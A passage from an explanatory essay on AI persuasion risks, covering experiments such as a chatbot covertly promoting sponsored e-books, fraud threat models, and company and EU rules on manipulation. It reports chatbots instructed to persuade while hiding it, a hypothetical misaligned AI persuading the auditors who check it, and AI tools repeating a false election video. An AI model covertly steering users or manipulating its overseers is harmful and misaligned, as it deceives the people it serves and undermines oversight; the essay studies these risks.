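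A company with a popular chatbot can reach many people but lacks opportunities to persuade them, as the eight-week experiment on universal basic income found. Velez and colleagues conclude that the company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect, which regulators could control more easily and customers would be more likely to resent. This conclusion applies to subjects users don't bring up themselves.

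The threat from AI companions is harder to judge. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and Brown, 2024) lists prolonged interaction and two-way exchange among the features that make persuasion by generative AI a new kind of risk. A ceiling on how much one conversation can persuade also limits a companion's total influence, unless part of each conversation's effect is permanent and the companion keeps finding new things to say.

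### When the effect on each person matters most

Suppose a criminal wants a firm to release a payment that three managers must each approve. The criminal can already get a message to all three, and they only have to stay persuaded until they sign. If the criminal has a 20% chance of persuading each manager, and the three decide independently, the chance of persuading all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A 40% chance with each manager raises it to 6.4%, and an 80% chance raises it to 51%.

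Each doubling of persuasiveness multiplies the chance of success by eight, so returns increase here. A ceiling at 40% would stop most such attempts. Nobody can estimate these chances from the experiments on political opinion, because an average shift of ten points on a policy scale doesn't predict whether a particular manager will approve a particular payment.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this threat in which an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend tries to persuade the people who audit it. Auditors have to read what the system writes, so it doesn't need to compete for their attention.

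### What an average effect leaves out

A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If a chatbot moved one user in 10,000 by 80 points and nobody else, the average would rise by 0.008 points, which no survey experiment could detect. If it had 100 million users, it would have moved 10,000 people that much.

An average effect loosely limits how many people a message could have moved a long way. If nobody moved away from the message's position, an average effect of 10 points means that at most 20% of people moved 50 points or more toward it. But 20% is still a lot of people, and someone planning a fraud needs to persuade only a few.

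Checking subgroups is of limited help. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups, and AI clearly beat the human persuaders in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. These results are averages over many people and compare AI with humans, so they can't show whether an occasional lonely or deluded person would respond very differently. Such people may also be less likely to sign up for paid surveys.

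A limit on political persuasion also does not carry over to other decisions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a real Kindle catalogue. The researchers had secretly and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with one of five AI models.

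| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

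The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias were scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When participants did notice bias in the chatbot told simply to persuade, 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Compared with the search page, the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points. On net, half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else switched to a sponsored book. No experiment on presidential candidates has found an effect close to this size. The difference makes sense because participants had no long-held loyalty to one e-book over another, had come for a recommendation, and had no rival bookseller trying to persuade them otherwise.

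The experiment also removed the usual obstacles to persuasion, because everyone assigned to the chatbot was already discussing what it was promoting, they decided on the spot, and the chatbot had some control over which books they saw. When the chatbot hid its aim, its advantage over the search page fell by about half, from 38.8 to 18.3 points. Even so, the covert version affected choices far more than covert persuasion affected support for a basic income, where it moved the share in favour by about one point.

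It is less clear how much people cared about these choices. At the end they could swap their book for a dollar, and only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, but it could equally mean that most participants cared little about any of the books. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in the persuasion conditions and by 1.2 on the search page, so most people who had wanted their book still wanted it. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot could steer someone's choice of pension or medical treatment nearly as easily.

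Some influence doesn't work by argument at all. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. El-Sayed and Brown think efforts to prevent harm have focused too much on the outcomes of persuasion, and propose also looking at its mechanisms. A limit on how far good arguments move people may not apply to a cloned voice asking for money, or an AI companion that makes its user feel guilty for logging off.

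Control of information is a third route. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims. It links the video to Russia and argues that a chatbot gives such a story more credibility than any social media post could. There is no estimate of how many votes the video changed. The tools did not have to be persuasive, since people who ask a factual question usually expect a factual answer.

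More people may try to influence AI answers as chatbots replace search engines. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) predicts that writers will shape their text so that AI answers include it, much as websites now compete for search rankings.

### Who would have the capability

A ceiling would also affect who can persuade. If returns to quality level off early, anyone who can run a small model has roughly the same persuasive power as a leading company. In the British experiments, one laptop-sized model matched an early GPT-4o once researchers selected its best replies. The e-book experiment supports this too, because it found no significant differences between its five models, two of which (DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) are openly available. But each model had only about 80 users per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of ten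 percentage points.

In that case, regulating a handful of large companies would not stop the capability from spreading. Its spread would matter less in elections, where both sides could use it and partly cancel each other out, than in scams such as romance fraud, where no opposing campaign tries to persuade the victim.

If special training keeps making AI more persuasive, the people who control it gain a lasting advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns or lobbying firms with the most capable AI could beat rivals who have a better case or more talented human advocates. The advantage would probably come as much from data on which conversations succeeded as from computing power.

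Campaigns rarely get such data, but a company that sells products through its chatbot could collect millions of conversations with recorded outcomes and use them to train a more persuasive chatbot. It is unknown whether skill at selling books would carry over to politics, but companies selling products seem likelier than election campaigns to discover how far training can go. AI companies also have a financial incentive to try, since, as Salvi and colleagues point out, AI use is growing faster than the revenue from it and companies are already testing sponsored content.

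### Whether the danger is overstated

Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that the models are persuasive but doubts that this will matter as much as people fear. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He says it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) also predicts smaller effects than people fear. It argues that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to transform them.

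Tadepalli also argues that if these models persuaded people in ordinary life as well as they do in experiments, someone should have seen the results by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use them.

This is good evidence against dramatic effects but poor evidence against modest ones. If campaigns could convert half their opponents by text message, polls would show it. But an average shift of 0.8 points, as in the invented example above, would be impossible to distinguish from everything else that moves an election, and no one can rerun the election without the AI. Campaigns have also had little time to act on the result of the contest in which AI beat expert humans, which ended only in May 2026.

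The case for concern is strongest for AI assistants, because the obstacles Simon describes are weakest there. People come to an assistant with a question and wait for its answer, so whoever controls the assistant doesn't need to attract attention. Chen and colleagues worry that malicious actors could gain control of assistants that people treat as authorities on politics. *Can AI persuade us?*, by Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, places the main risk in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content, which a ceiling on the persuasiveness of single messages would not affect. Simon himself warned in an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, that AI could damage democracy by slowly eroding trust in institutions, even if it decides no elections.

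Some people expect AI persuasion to have far larger effects than it does now. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted in 2023 that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that many people were "going to get one-shotted" (won over in a single encounter) by super-persuasive AI, and that he might be one of them. Tadepalli quotes both.

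Whether AI has reached the first of these depends on the definition. In text, it is already more persuasive than the human experts it has been compared with. But it is far from being able to talk anyone into anything, since about half of the people who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking with AI.

However, these experiments weren't designed to find such an ability. No ethics board would let researchers try to talk participants into ruining themselves, and a 0 to 100 scale of agreement with a pension reform can't measure that ability. The results therefore suggest that irresistible persuasion is unlikely from the models tested, but they give little basis for predicting what much more capable models could do.

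AI persuasion might also be dangerous without being irresistible. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that the larger risk may come after developers have solved alignment in a narrow sense, so that AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. The danger then would be that people still lack the judgement to keep persuasive technology from distorting what they believe and value.

### How companies and the EU treat manipulation

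In December 2023, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, made persuasion one of four tracked risks. The highest risk level for persuasion, "critical", described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

In April 2025 the company dropped the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that it would deal with persuasion in other ways: through the rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To be tracked under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk now has to meet five criteria:

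- someone can identify a plausible path to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- the harm was not possible in the same way with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy

OpenAI thought persuasion didn't fit the criteria. Gradual influence on public opinion would have trouble meeting the last one, and a swung election might not count as severe harm under the third, however large the persuasive effect. The framework does still cover pressure on key individuals in one place, the definition of "long-range autonomy", which OpenAI kept as a subject for research. That definition includes successful social engineering, which means tricking people into giving help or access.

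The blogger thezvi, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was "definitely not okay" with the change. thezvi had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first version because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

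European rules have since brought it back. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code covers distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it includes both election influence and pressure on a few individuals.

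According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have to develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. They must also set their own thresholds for acceptable risk in advance, and hold back or restrict any model that exceeds them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, accordingly lists harmful manipulation as a risk with its own tiers. OpenAI describes it as building on the Preparedness Framework, which leaves persuasion out. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but persuasion does not seem to have been a reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to a model's hacking ability and a security breach.

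Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions, and severe harm could reasonably result. Before such a model is released, its safety case (a documented argument that the risk is under control) must be reviewed.

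In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models but considered the capability too poorly understood to make commitments about it. Anthropic has since signed the EU Code, as have OpenAI and Google, so all three have to assess harmful manipulation.

The AI Act also bans some manipulation regardless of a model's measured ability. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to the same end. Nudging someone towards a sponsored novel would probably not count as causing significant harm, though rules on undisclosed advertising might apply.

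A capability threshold works best against pressure on key individuals, where harm depends on how persuasive the model is. It is poorly suited to detecting mass influence. If persuasiveness has levelled off, each new model will score about the same as the last, even as the number of people who take its advice grows from millions to billions. To detect mass influence, a developer would also need to measure how often its models give advice on consequential decisions and check whether anyone has slanted the answers.
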